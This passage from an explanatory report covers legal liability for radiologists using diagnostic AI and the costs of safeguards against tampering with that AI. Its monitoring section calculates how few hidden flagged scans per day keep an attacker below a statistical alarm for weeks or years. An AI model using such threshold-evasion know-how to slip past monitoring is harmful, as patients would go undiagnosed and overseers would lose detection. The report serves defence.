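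In a follow-up study published in *Nature Health* in 2026, the AI again found a brain bleed that the radiologist missed. Jurors blamed the radiologist 75% of the time when the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result, and 53% of the time when the radiologist had first read it without AI (Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*). Reading without AI first may therefore protect the doctor better than the patient, since it barely reduced the influence of wrong advice in the Milan experiment. Nobody knows whether it also reduces liability when the AI misses the abnormality (AJMC, 2026).

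Knowing the AI's error rate also made jurors more sympathetic to radiologists who had disagreed with it. The Royal College of Radiologists' draft would require suppliers to state sensitivity and specificity alongside their results, which would give doctors some of the figures they need for a defence. Those figures would come from ordinary scans, so the software's error rate under attack could be much higher.

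Liability also affects developers' incentive to make their products robust. Bettelheim reports that in an Alabama lawsuit over a death, the developer of a heart-screening tool escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians when AI they use as intended injures a patient, and for developers to carry adequate insurance. Such laws might make doctors less afraid to reject an alarm, but only if rejecting it counts as using the AI as intended. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists' draft leaves radiologists legally responsible for interpreting scans whether or not they use AI.

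### What the safeguards cost

The main drawback of an unaided first read is the extra time it takes. If it adds 20 seconds per X-ray, a department that reads 200 X-rays a day spends an extra 67 minutes. Recording each first impression, as the Milan study recommends, would take even longer.

Digital signatures take little of a radiologist's time when they work, but the hospital has to upgrade or replace equipment that cannot create or check them, manage the keys, and make sure every system that alters a file re-signs it. It also needs a rule for unsigned scans from other clinics. Refusing to show them could delay treatment, so it makes sense for a radiologist to read them without AI.

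Monitoring the AI's outputs is cheap but can easily miss a careful attacker. Suppose the software normally flags 20% of 200 X-rays a day, or 40. By chance, this number varies with a variance of 200 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32. If an attacker hides k of the flagged scans each day, the shortfall after n days is k·n, and it reaches three standard deviations, a common level for an alarm, when

k·n = 3·√(32n), so n = 288/k²

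| Flagged scans hidden | Time until the alarm level |
|---|---|
| 20 a day | 1 day |
| 5 a day | 12 days |
| 2 a day | 72 days |
| 1 a week | About 39 years |

Real departments would do worse, because the number of abnormal X-rays also changes with the season and with the patients who are referred.

Individual disagreements between the AI and radiologists may be more revealing. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists, recommends tracking how often they disagree and checking the AI against pathology results or patients' outcomes where possible. If the software labels a scan normal despite a huge tumour, somebody should compare the file it received with the scanner's original. This takes staff time and works only if a radiologist or a later test finds the tumour. The guidance also asks hospitals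 to report events that almost caused an injury, which would include an attack that a radiologist caught in time.

Finally, a hospital that suspects an attack has to be able to switch the AI off. In the MASAI trial, AI reduced radiologists' reading by 44%. Without the AI, a programme that had cut its staff to match would have about 1.8 times (1/0.56) as much reading as it was staffed for. Most British radiology departments would have less trouble, since 56% report that AI has not changed their workload and 37% that it has increased it, according to the Royal College of Radiologists. A screening programme without spare radiologists could postpone appointments or use single reading for a few weeks, but would then find some cancers later.
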